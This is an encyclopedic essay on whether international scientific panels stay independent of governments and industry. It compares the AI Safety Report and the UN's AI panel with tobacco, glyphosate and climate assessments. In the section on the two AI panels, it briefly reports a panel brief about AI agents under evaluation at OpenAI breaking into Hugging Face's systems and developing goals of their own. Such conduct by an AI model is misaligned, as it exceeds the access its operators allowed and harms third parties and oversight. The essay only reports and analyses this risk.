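# Independence of international AI science panels from governments and industry

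## What independence means for a scientific panel

Governments deciding whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence need to know what the science supports. Since 2023 they have set up two international bodies to assess it, both with a promise of independence. When the UN appointed its panel in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). Independence here means that the experts who write an assessment can reach and publish findings that the people who appoint, fund or employ them would rather not see.

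### The two panels

The older body produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The British government commissioned it after hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, chairs it. An interim edition came out in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Each surveys existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts, and the writers incorporate their comments "where appropriate". Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation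 of mostly rich countries) named the members of the advisory panel. The writers had "full discretion" over the content, and they make no specific policy recommendations. The secretariat, which organises the work, is split between the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), in August 2025. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of a government or employer. In March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic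 briefs. It published a *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its first brief, published in September, covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Because Bengio chairs or co-chairs both bodies, agreement between them may not be independent confirmation.

Neither panel recommends policy. The physicist Klaus Gottstein and the lawyer Nele Matz gave the usual reason in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (2007), well before either panel existed. They argued that what should be done is a political question, and that scientists do better to set out the options with their risks and costs. Avoiding recommendations also keeps a panel out of some disputes with governments, though describing a risk can be enough to start one.

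### Six points of pressure

An outside party can try to change a panel's assessment through the mandate, the choice of members, the staff, the funding, the members' own interests or the final text.

Governments can restrict what a panel examines through its mandate, without pressuring any of its scientists. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the third draft of the UN resolution added an explicit limit to the non-military domain. The final version kept this limit, so the UN Panel can write about child safety or labour markets but not about autonomous weapons, however strong the evidence on them becomes.

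Negotiators fought harder over the choice of members. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some way to give the panel administrative guidance afterwards. Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, anyone could apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people with "due consideration" to the names that states put forward, and the Assembly appointed the members. This process separates nomination from appointment. As an example of what can happen when governments control both, Gottstein and Matz describe the expert bodies under the UN conventions on climate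 and biodiversity, which consisted of government representatives who were not necessarily expected to depart from their government's position.

One government could disable a scientific panel's support staff without disputing the science. In February 2025 the American space agency NASA ended its contract with the group that coordinated one of the three working groups of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Dance (2025), in *How Trump could be derailing major global climate report*, reported that the decision left about a third of the next assessment with no staff to pull it together. Nine of the ten people in the support unit were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. The Trump administration also barred NASA's chief scientist, Katherine Calvin,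 who co-chaired the working group, from traveling to a meeting in China.

Funding also affects a panel's independence, usually less visibly. The General Assembly told the UN secretariat to support the UN Panel "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which they must make public. On 19 June 2026 Bengio briefed the Assembly on the panel's progress. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), he praised a working retreat its members had held in Madrid, said more such meetings would be vital, and asked the delegates to keep funding them. Those delegates represented governments whose handling of AI the panel has to assess. This is dependence more than pressure, and nothing in the exchange suggests that a donor had set conditions. The risk is greater when a donor earmarks money for a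 particular activity or output.

The members also bring interests of their own. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 experts on the UN Panel have their main job at a large American technology firm, and he adds that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. An expert in that position knows which findings would be awkward for the firm without being told. A conflict of interest is a present interest, usually financial or professional, that could impair an expert's judgement or give someone an unfair advantage. Bias is a firm view or commitment on the question under assessment, and many conflict rules treat it separately. An economist who owns shares in a chip maker has a conflict of interest when assessing the chip industry. An economist who has argued for ten years that AI will not destroy jobs may have a bias, but that alone is not a conflict.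 Disclosure means declaring an interest, recusal means stepping out of the part of the work that the interest affects, and exclusion means being barred from the panel. The General Assembly required every candidate to disclose their interests and those who became members to keep doing so. It excluded employees of the UN system but not employees of AI companies.

Governments can limit a panel's independence most directly by controlling its final text. In late October 2025, governments met for five days to approve the summary for policymakers of GEO-7, the UN Environment Programme's assessment of the state of the environment, on which 287 scientists had worked. Governments negotiate such a summary line by line and can adopt it only by consensus. eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* describes how Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing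 out fossil fuels. The scientists' report came out without a summary, for the first time in the series. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment, told BBC News that a few countries "basically just hijacked the process", a remark reprinted in e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’*. Watson said the American delegation stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference to say that it could not agree with most of the report.

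Governments have no such veto over the AI panels. The Safety Report's writers decide which comments to accept, and the findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *FAQ*.

### Why governments have a part at all

Oweke argues that too much government involvement can ruin a panel's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Governments heed bodies that they were involved in and that seem to understand their circumstances, while scientists and the public trust bodies that governments do not steer. Ressa took up his argument before the General Assembly on 19 June and credited him with naming the panel's central question, whether science can stay independent of politics and of the industry that builds the technology. Bengio told the same meeting,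 whose delegates had appointed the panel four months earlier, that it was independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself".

Concern about the independence of AI science panels predates the panels. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI", modelled partly on the IPCC, to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, and listed politicisation among the commission's key challenges. Bengio was a co-author, as were researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so one of the early proposals for such a body came partly from the industry it would assess.

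A framework from research on environmental policy explains why the dilemma is hard to escape. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied cases such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, and asked when decision makers use scientific information. The journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) made the framework widely available. The framework has three parts. Salience is how relevant the information is to the choices someone faces. Credibility is whether that person perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether they perceive the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to the values and concerns of different parties. All three are judgements by an audience, so a physicist in Geneva can find a report credible while a delegate from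 Kampala considers it illegitimate.

Cash and colleagues make two further claims that matter here. First, an assessment has to clear a threshold on all three attributes at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little salience for the governments it was meant to serve, because its authors asked questions that those governments did not care about, and the governments largely ignored it. In the early IPCC the weak point was legitimacy: participants from developing countries began to object that the process lacked scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Second, a measure that raises one attribute often lowers another. Officials who help to frame the questions make the answers more useful, and also make it look as if politics has shaped the science. A wall between scientists and officials has the opposite effect on both counts. (Cash and colleagues also allow that some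 measures help on several counts at once, so the trade-off is a tendency and no law.)

Oweke uses "political legitimacy" to mean both that governments find a panel responsive to their priorities, which is close to salience, and that they find it representative, which is closer to legitimacy in Cash's sense. Separating the two is useful because an open call and a geographical balance of members can help governments see a panel as representative without giving any of them a say over its findings.

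The other half of the dilemma, that governments heed advice they helped to produce, is less certain than it sounds. Involving governments may be necessary to get their attention, but it does not guarantee it. Gottstein and Matz observed that most politicians listen to scientific advice only when it agrees with plans they already have. The GEO-7 negotiation gave every government a part in producing the summary so that all of them would support it, but the negotiation ended without a summary.

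### Influence, opportunity and appearance

Critics who say a scientific panel is not independent may mean that somebody changed what it published, that somebody was in a position to do so, or that it looks as though somebody did. Each claim needs different evidence.

Actual influence means that an outside party's intervention made the published text differ from what the authors would have written on the evidence alone. Showing it requires evidence of both the intervention and the resulting change, such as successive drafts, a reviewer's demand and the authors' reply, correspondence, or a participant's account. The GEO-7 summary is an example, because the objections and the objectors' names are public and the governments stopped the summary from being issued. This finding applies only to the summary. The governments left the full report alone, and Inger Andersen, who heads the UN Environment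 Programme, maintained that its integrity was beyond question.

Most cases are less clear. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that delegates would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A cautious sentence in the *Preliminary Report* may therefore come from ordinary compromise, but it would look the same if someone had softened it to please a donor. An author who expects trouble may also drop a point before anyone asks, which leaves no trace in the drafts.

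Opportunity for influence means that a party could influence the panel at one of the six points, whether or not it does. The evidence is mostly in documents such as resolutions, contracts, budgets, employment records and the rules on who sees drafts. The British government had an opportunity to influence the 2026 Safety Report because nine of the 14 people in the secretariat worked at its AI Security Institute. The UN has a similar opportunity with the UN Panel. Oweke recalls that member states were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Yet the panel's own *FAQ* names that office and its head as the coordinators, while stating that the staff do not direct the scientific work. Neither arrangement shows whether anyone used the opportunity.

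A panel has the appearance of influence if a reasonably informed outsider would suspect that it had been influenced. Evidence of this comes from surveys, press coverage and the reasons that delegations give for rejecting a finding. A week after the *Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had given no amounts, conditions or declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) went further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would give donors an opportunity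 to influence the panel, but would not by themselves show that a donor had changed a finding.

Four days before Ahmed's article, the members had published their brief on the OpenAI incident. According to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief's "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", and its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this published, so the brief is decent evidence that the company's backers do not simply dictate the text. It is weaker evidence of independence from the states that appoint and fund the members, because it examined a company's conduct.

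A scientific panel must appear independent as well as be independent. Cash and colleagues explain that few readers can check the science themselves, so they judge its credibility "by proxy", using the process, the people who took part and the organisations that supported the work. For example, a minister who cannot test a claim about AI agents can still judge the panel by its list of donors.

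## Industry influence on health, food and chemical assessments, 1950s to 2026

For decades tobacco companies kept their names off the donor lists that a minister might use to judge a panel. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned how they did it only after American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. In October 1999 WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, announced a committee of outside experts to search the files, led by Thomas Zeltner, head of the Swiss public health office. The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (WHO, 2000), gives names, dates and, in several cases, fees.

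In 1954, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest American tobacco firms and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations company, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill had convinced them that funding research would serve them better than shunning it, because funded research could keep the link between smoking and disease in doubt. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the sugar industry had set up a similar foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

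### What the tobacco files showed

In November 1988 senior executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, to plan how to counter 26 threats to their business, with WHO's tobacco programme at the top of the list. Much of the plan relied on others to speak for the industry. Tobacco companies funded and directed the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to represent farmers, and used it to lobby delegates from developing countries. The association argued that tobacco control was a rich countries' cause and would ruin growers in poor ones. By the mid-1990s the companies believed that this lobbying had produced pro-tobacco amendments in WHO's assembly and favourable reports from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

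The tobacco industry also paid someone working inside a scientific panel. EBDCs, a group of fungicides used on tobacco and other crops, break down into ethylene thiourea, and in the 1980s evidence mounted that this chemical causes cancer. International safety limits for pesticides come from the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel run by WHO and the FAO. If the panel had found no safe intake, manufacturers might have stopped making EBDCs. CORESTA, a tobacco industry research organisation, hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a retired WHO official who had run WHO's side of the panel. He wrote safety reviews, which tobacco industry scientists edited, and sent them to the panel under the name of an "International Toxicology Information Centre", without mentioning CORESTA. WHO's staff, who did not know who was behind the reviews, asked him to serve as a temporary adviser, and CORESTA paid him nearly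 $100,000 over two years to do so. In November 1993 the panel set a safe intake for ethylene thiourea that agreed with Vettorazzi's reports but not with the conclusions of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Zeltner's committee could not say whether Vettorazzi had changed the verdict, because the panel had kept too little record of how it reached its decision. The evidence proves only that he had an opportunity to influence the panel. The committee also noticed that WHO was short of money, so its officials had a reason not to look closely at who was paying for their adviser.

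The companies spent far more on opposing a study of second-hand smoke by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency in Lyon. From 1993 Philip Morris tried to delay the study, influence its wording and reduce its effect on policy. Outside scientists, who often did not reveal their industry ties, contacted the investigators and obtained confidential information about the design and early results. None of this appears to have altered the findings. The companies had more success with the press. They distorted the statistics and got journalists around the world to report that the study had found no added risk of lung cancer. A check of IARC's text would have found no sign of interference, even though the campaign had succeeded in changing how the study was reported.

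The WHO committee acknowledged that its inquiry had limits. Lawyers had collected the files for American smoking cases, so the files covered WHO only incidentally, and most of the material on it dated from before 1995. The committee interviewed only about a dozen people. It wanted to check WHO's budget files for signs that companies had caused a loss of funds, but many no longer existed and others were almost impossible to find. It also largely accepted company documents as accurate, which is risky because lobbyists tend to overstate what they achieve. A British American Tobacco memo from 1991 credited Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer on a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas, with getting tobacco removed from the office's priorities for the year. An official there disputed that he had such influence, and Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him, although the files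 include his bills.

Philip Morris rejected the conclusions. Its European vice-president, David Davies, told Swissinfo (*WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*) that the documents did not show obstruction, but admitted that the company had probably been "too aggressive". Zeltner told BBC News (*Big tobacco accused of dirty tricks*, 2000) that his committee had not really analysed whether the companies had broken the law.

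### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Fifteen years later, IARC and the joint pesticide meeting gave seemingly opposite answers about glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. In March 2015 an IARC working group classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the pesticide meeting concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

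The two panels had answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer. The pesticide meeting assesses risk, meaning how likely harm is at people's actual exposures, in this case from residues in food. IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so plutonium and processed meat are both in the top category. A herbicide could therefore cause cancer in some people who spray it for years without measurably harming people who eat bread containing its residues. WHO called the two reports "different, yet complementary", according to Chemistry World's *UN and WHO panel conclude the herbicide glyphosate is ‘unlikely’ to cause cancer*.

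That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the panels also seem to have interpreted the evidence differently. According to its reasoning as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Contradicting IARC, World Health Organization says glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (2016), the pesticide meeting considered studies of people exposed at work, which IARC had also weighed. So critics of each verdict looked for reasons to distrust the people who reached it.

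Both leaders of the pesticide meeting had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body with industry funding. Alan Boobis, who chaired the meeting, was vice-president of ILSI Europe, and Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* added that he had consulted for companies such as Sumitomo Chemical. Neslen (2016), in *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk*, reported that the co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of an ILSI institute, and that in 2012 ILSI had taken $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers. Fifteen years earlier, WHO's own tobacco staff had accused cigarette companies of using ILSI against WHO, according to *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001), a news report in the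 *BMJ*. Still, the ILSI ties were less direct than taking money from Monsanto personally, and nobody produced evidence that either man had biased the meeting's conclusion.

IARC's critics concentrated on Christopher Portier, an American scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. They said he also had contracts with law firms suing Monsanto. IARC (2018) replied that it knew of no such contract at the time of the meeting. It had admitted him only as an "invited specialist" because of his work for the campaign group, so he could speak and read drafts but took no part in the evaluation. It had also published his declared interest two months before the meeting. This was a form of recusal, and it let IARC answer criticism of Portier's role much better than WHO could answer criticism of Vettorazzi's.

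### The campaign against the cancer agency

Critics attacked IARC's handling of evidence as well as its members' interests. Reuters reported that IARC had edited "non-carcinogenic" findings out of its draft. IARC answered that most of the changes concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which gave the working group too little information to judge the studies for itself. Reuters also reported that IARC had missed new results from a long-running study of American farm workers. IARC said that those results came out 30 months after the meeting, and that the working group had already considered the study's earlier results, which showed no link with lymphoma. The French newspaper Le Monde reported that Monsanto's own observer, in documents a court later made public, said the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines.

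The scientists themselves also came under pressure. Le Monde found that Monsanto's law firm sent the same letter to every non-American member of the working group. Scientific American's *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents* describes how IARC told panel members in April 2016 not to release drafts, after they had received legal demands for their papers, and how critics then attacked the agency for secrecy. IARC argued that confidential drafts protect scientists from interference and that the joint pesticide meeting keeps its drafts confidential too. This is a fair defence of confidential drafts, but it does not justify poor record-keeping. Zeltner's committee had failed to settle the Vettorazzi question because the pesticide meeting kept so few written records.

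In November and December 2017, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to IARC's director, Christopher Wild, about the glyphosate evaluation and asked for a witness. When IARC did not immediately supply one, the lawmakers threatened to end federal support, which had totaled more than $48 million since 1985, according to GMWatch's *IARC rebuts House committee criticisms about glyphosate cancer warning*, a reposted news report. Wild declined and invited them to Lyon. IARC did not change its classification. The pressure now came from a government instead of a company, but IARC traced the arguments behind it largely to the agrochemical industry and sympathetic media. IARC is an interested party, but the court files described below support at least part of its account.

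Coordination between the panels has since improved. In July 2023 IARC and the joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives announced their findings on the sweetener aspartame on the same day. IARC classified it as "possibly carcinogenic", a weaker category than glyphosate's, and the additives committee kept its existing daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The headlines were still confusing, but the two bodies explained the difference together.

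American objections to IARC have shifted from its conclusions to its choice of topics. IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026) record a debate in May 2026 over a new procedure that gives WHO three weeks to comment on proposed topics before IARC announces them, but no power over the science. The American delegate, Julie Jolles, declined to adopt it. She said that the food committees had the primary role in food safety, including the evaluation of cancer risk, and that IARC should not spend resources on "duplicative evaluations". Several other states supported the procedure, but without consensus the council could only take note of it. If the American view prevailed, IARC would leave food chemicals to panels that address a narrower question, without anyone having to dispute a study.

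### The ghostwritten review

Monsanto's internal emails became public in 2017 through a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their lymphoma. In one, an employee proposed keeping down the cost of a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review the same way. That review, published under the names of Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, found no health risk to humans. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, two researchers who traced its influence, wrote in Undark (2025) that a Monsanto employee had hoped it would become "'the' reference on Roundup and glyphosate safety". It ended up among the most cited 0.1 percent of articles on glyphosate.

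The journal retracted the review only in late 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) explains that it took so long because nobody had complained to the editor, Martin van den Berg, until Kaurov and Oreskes did. He cited the hidden co-authors, the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed, and, as Nestle (2026) notes, possible undisclosed payments to the authors. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintained that the acknowledgements had properly credited Monsanto's scientists.

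The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more papers, from 2013 and 2015, whose authors' names appear in the same emails, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The authors stand by both papers, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd". The EPA cited both papers in a 2018 document on glyphosate. The 2015 paper, led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, lists a Monsanto employee as a co-author and fits IARC's description of the review that its working group declined to rely on.

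In July 2026, 66 scientists called for the first retraction to be reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the editor found no scientific flaw, that the original authors had disclosed the limits on their access to data, and that regulators who saw all the studies reached similar conclusions. They are right that a ghostwritten paper can be correct, and the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The European Chemicals Agency found again in September 2026 that it does not, as Henderson (2026), in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, reported. But the readers of the 2000 review thought that three academics had written it, and many of them had no other way to judge it. The signatories have interests of their own too. They include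 Greim himself, along with the current and the previous editor-in-chief of the journal that published the two papers under investigation. (One of the researchers who asked for those retractions has been a paid expert witness against Monsanto.)

Ghostwriting is hard for a panel to defend against because it happens before the panel meets. A panel that summarises the published literature takes in whatever companies have put there, without anyone having to approach a member. John Ioannidis of Stanford told AFP that such papers are "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation. The consequences can be serious. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that people cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA has approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

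### How often sponsorship goes with conclusions

Researchers have tried to measure how common industry influence is beyond the weed killer scandal by sorting large numbers of studies according to who paid for them. The best-known attempt is a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies with industry sponsors reported favourable results for a drug or device 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks for bias did not explain the gap, because the sponsored studies did about as well on them as the rest, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

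Among trials with industry funding, the share that comes from industry seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent), compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80 percent).

Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's makers had paid for the study than when industry had paid nothing. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

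The work on artificial sweeteners is closer to what a panel does because it compared literature reviews rather than single experiments. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Competing industries funded the other four, which all reached unfavourable conclusions. These numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the last group suggests that conclusions follow the sponsor's interest even when that interest is in an unfavourable result.

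These correlations do not prove that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may choose to fund trials of products they already expect to work, or researchers who already agree with them, and disappointing results may never reach a journal. Sponsors also do much of the work themselves. In *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which the academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor. The correlations cannot separate these explanations, which call for different remedies, or identify which papers are wrong. They also do not measure the effect of one funded expert on a panel, where 20 or 40 other experts can argue back.

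### The argument from expertise

Companies reply that barring the experts they fund deprives a panel of the people who know the subject best. When the US Institute of Medicine was choosing a committee to assess supposedly safer cigarettes, one tobacco company wrote that it was "not clear" the committee had anyone with in-depth knowledge of cigarettes, and offered its own scientists' help. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes the letter, which cited Canada as a better example. Canada had given industry scientists three of the ten seats on a 1996 committee on cigarette design. The committee's reports printed the industry members' dissents, some of which challenged widely accepted facts, directly under the majority's conclusions.

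The argument is self-serving, but it has some merit. Cigarette makers did know more about cigarettes than anyone else, and Vettorazzi was an authority on pesticides. IARC's practice shows that a panel can hear such people without giving them a vote. The Monsanto observer in 2015 had access to all the drafts and discussions. In late 2025, IARC evaluated pesticides for the first time in ten years, and employees of Syngenta, BASF and Bayer attended. The published summary, *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025), discloses their employers.

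Keeping industry out limits the data a panel can use more than it limits the choice of experts. IARC considers only studies that outsiders can read in enough detail to check, which leaves out much of what companies submit privately to regulators. Critics call this cherry-picking, and IARC may miss sound evidence as a result, but companies can fix that by publishing their studies. The loss of experts is harder to avoid. In a field where most experts have taken industry money at some point, a strict ban would leave very few, and those few might share a point of view. WHO and other bodies later wrote conflict-of-interest rules meant to distinguish between kinds of industry ties.

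### What could work on an AI panel

Several of these methods could be used on an AI panel with little adaptation. A company could pay an expert through an institute with a neutral name, and the panel would find out only if the expert declared it. The panel would also face a familiar temptation not to ask, since the General Assembly told the UN to support it within existing resources. A company could copy the growers' association tactic by encouraging poorer countries to see AI safety as a rich countries' concern. Many delegates already hold that view for their own reasons, so the company's influence would be hard to detect. Companies could also misreport the panel's findings to journalists or threaten its budget without having access to the panel.

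Ghostwriting would be less useful to AI companies. A review of glyphosate from 2000 could still shape policy 25 years later because the molecule had not changed, but a paper on the safety of one AI model goes out of date when the next model replaces it. AI companies also have less need to publish under other people's names, because they publish a good deal of the field's research under their own. Their large role in research also weakens IARC's best defence, which is to ignore evidence it cannot check. Any laboratory can buy glyphosate and test it on rats, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released, so an AI panel that followed IARC's approach would have to ignore some of the most important evidence.

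Cigarette makers also all wanted the same answer, whereas AI companies compete with one another. A finding that hurts one may help another, as with the sweetener reviews that rival industries paid for, so it is harder to guess from experts' funding which way they might lean. In response to IARC's verdict on glyphosate, California moved to label the chemical as a carcinogen and cancer patients sued. The AI panels do not classify anything, so companies have less reason to fight over any single sentence, although a brief on an incident at a named company gives that company more reason to do so.

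The largest difference may be how much outsiders can find out. Almost everything known about Vettorazzi and the ghostwritten review came from files that courts forced companies to hand over. No comparable archive covers AI companies' dealings with the two panels, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

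## The climate panel under political pressure, 1988 to 2026

Much of the pressure on the IPCC has come from its own members. The panel consists of 195 governments, which decide what reports to produce, agree on their outlines, set the budget and elect the leadership. Several hundred scientists write each assessment as volunteers. Observers attend the governments' meetings and publish accounts of them, so outsiders can often find out who asked for what without a court ordering the release of documents.

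### Why governments wanted a seat

Before the IPCC there was a smaller advisory group that governments did not control. Two UN agencies and an international federation of scientific bodies set it up after scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned in 1985 that the next century could bring unprecedented warming. Its handful of experts spoke only for themselves. *Analysing the IPCC as actors, activities and forms of authority* lists Shardul Agrawala's two 1998 articles among the most detailed histories of what happened next. Agrawala traced the IPCC's intergovernmental design largely to Washington, where federal agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some wanted a treaty and others wanted more research, but neither camp wanted a few scientists whom no government had chosen to take the lead. Both could accept an assessment under government supervision.

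Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, wanted governments involved for a different reason. He argued that many countries, especially poor ones, would not trust an assessment in which their own people had played no part. An agreement between two conservative leaders, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, eased the panel's creation in 1988, according to Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal.

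### How a scientist becomes an author

Once governments have agreed on a report's outline, the IPCC secretariat sends a call for experts to national focal points, the government offices that deal with the panel, and to observer organisations, which include universities and campaign groups (Standring, *Participant Diversity*). Most applicants go through their focal point, often an environment ministry or weather service, which forwards some names and drops the rest (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). The IPCC's bureau, made up of the chair, the vice-chairs and the leaders of the working groups, makes the final choice. Governments elect the bureau for an assessment cycle of five to seven years.

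The IPCC separates nomination from appointment, but governments influence both, since they nominate candidates and elect the bureau that selects authors from the list. The bureau has real choice. For the sixth assessment it received 2,858 nominations and at first picked 721 authors, about one in four. It looks at publications and citations, which favour scientists at rich universities, and then adjusts for region, gender and previous experience. Each chapter should normally have at least two lead authors from developing countries.

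Governments have probably kept more scientists off the panel by neglecting to nominate anyone than by deliberately excluding people. The IPCC surveyed its focal points, the government contacts who nominate scientists, about the fourth assessment (2007). More than 90 percent of those in developed countries had nominated somebody, compared with only half in developing countries and former communist economies. Some scientists get round their government's failure to nominate them by applying through an international organisation or another country.

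The gap has narrowed. By Tandon's count, the seventh assessment, now in preparation, has more than 660 authors, and a record 42 percent of them work at institutions in the global south. Thirteen authors work in Saudi Arabia, including five at a petroleum research centre and one at the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. An oil company employee has an obvious interest in the findings. But this employee is one of several hundred authors, and the bureau also chose the chapter's other authors, so the appointment gives Aramco little more than an opportunity for influence.

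### The attack on Benjamin Santer

The first big fight over a finding followed a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, where governments accepted that the evidence pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had objected. Benjamin Santer, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the lead author of the chapter supporting that finding. He revised the chapter after the meeting, partly because the American and other governments had asked the authors to take account of the discussion. He removed a concluding section that the other chapters did not have, including some sentences that stressed uncertainty.

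In the spring of 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, circulated a paper accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz, who had earlier advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on which medical research to fund, had taken no part in the assessment. Santer replied, with about 40 other IPCC scientists, that he had followed the rules and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

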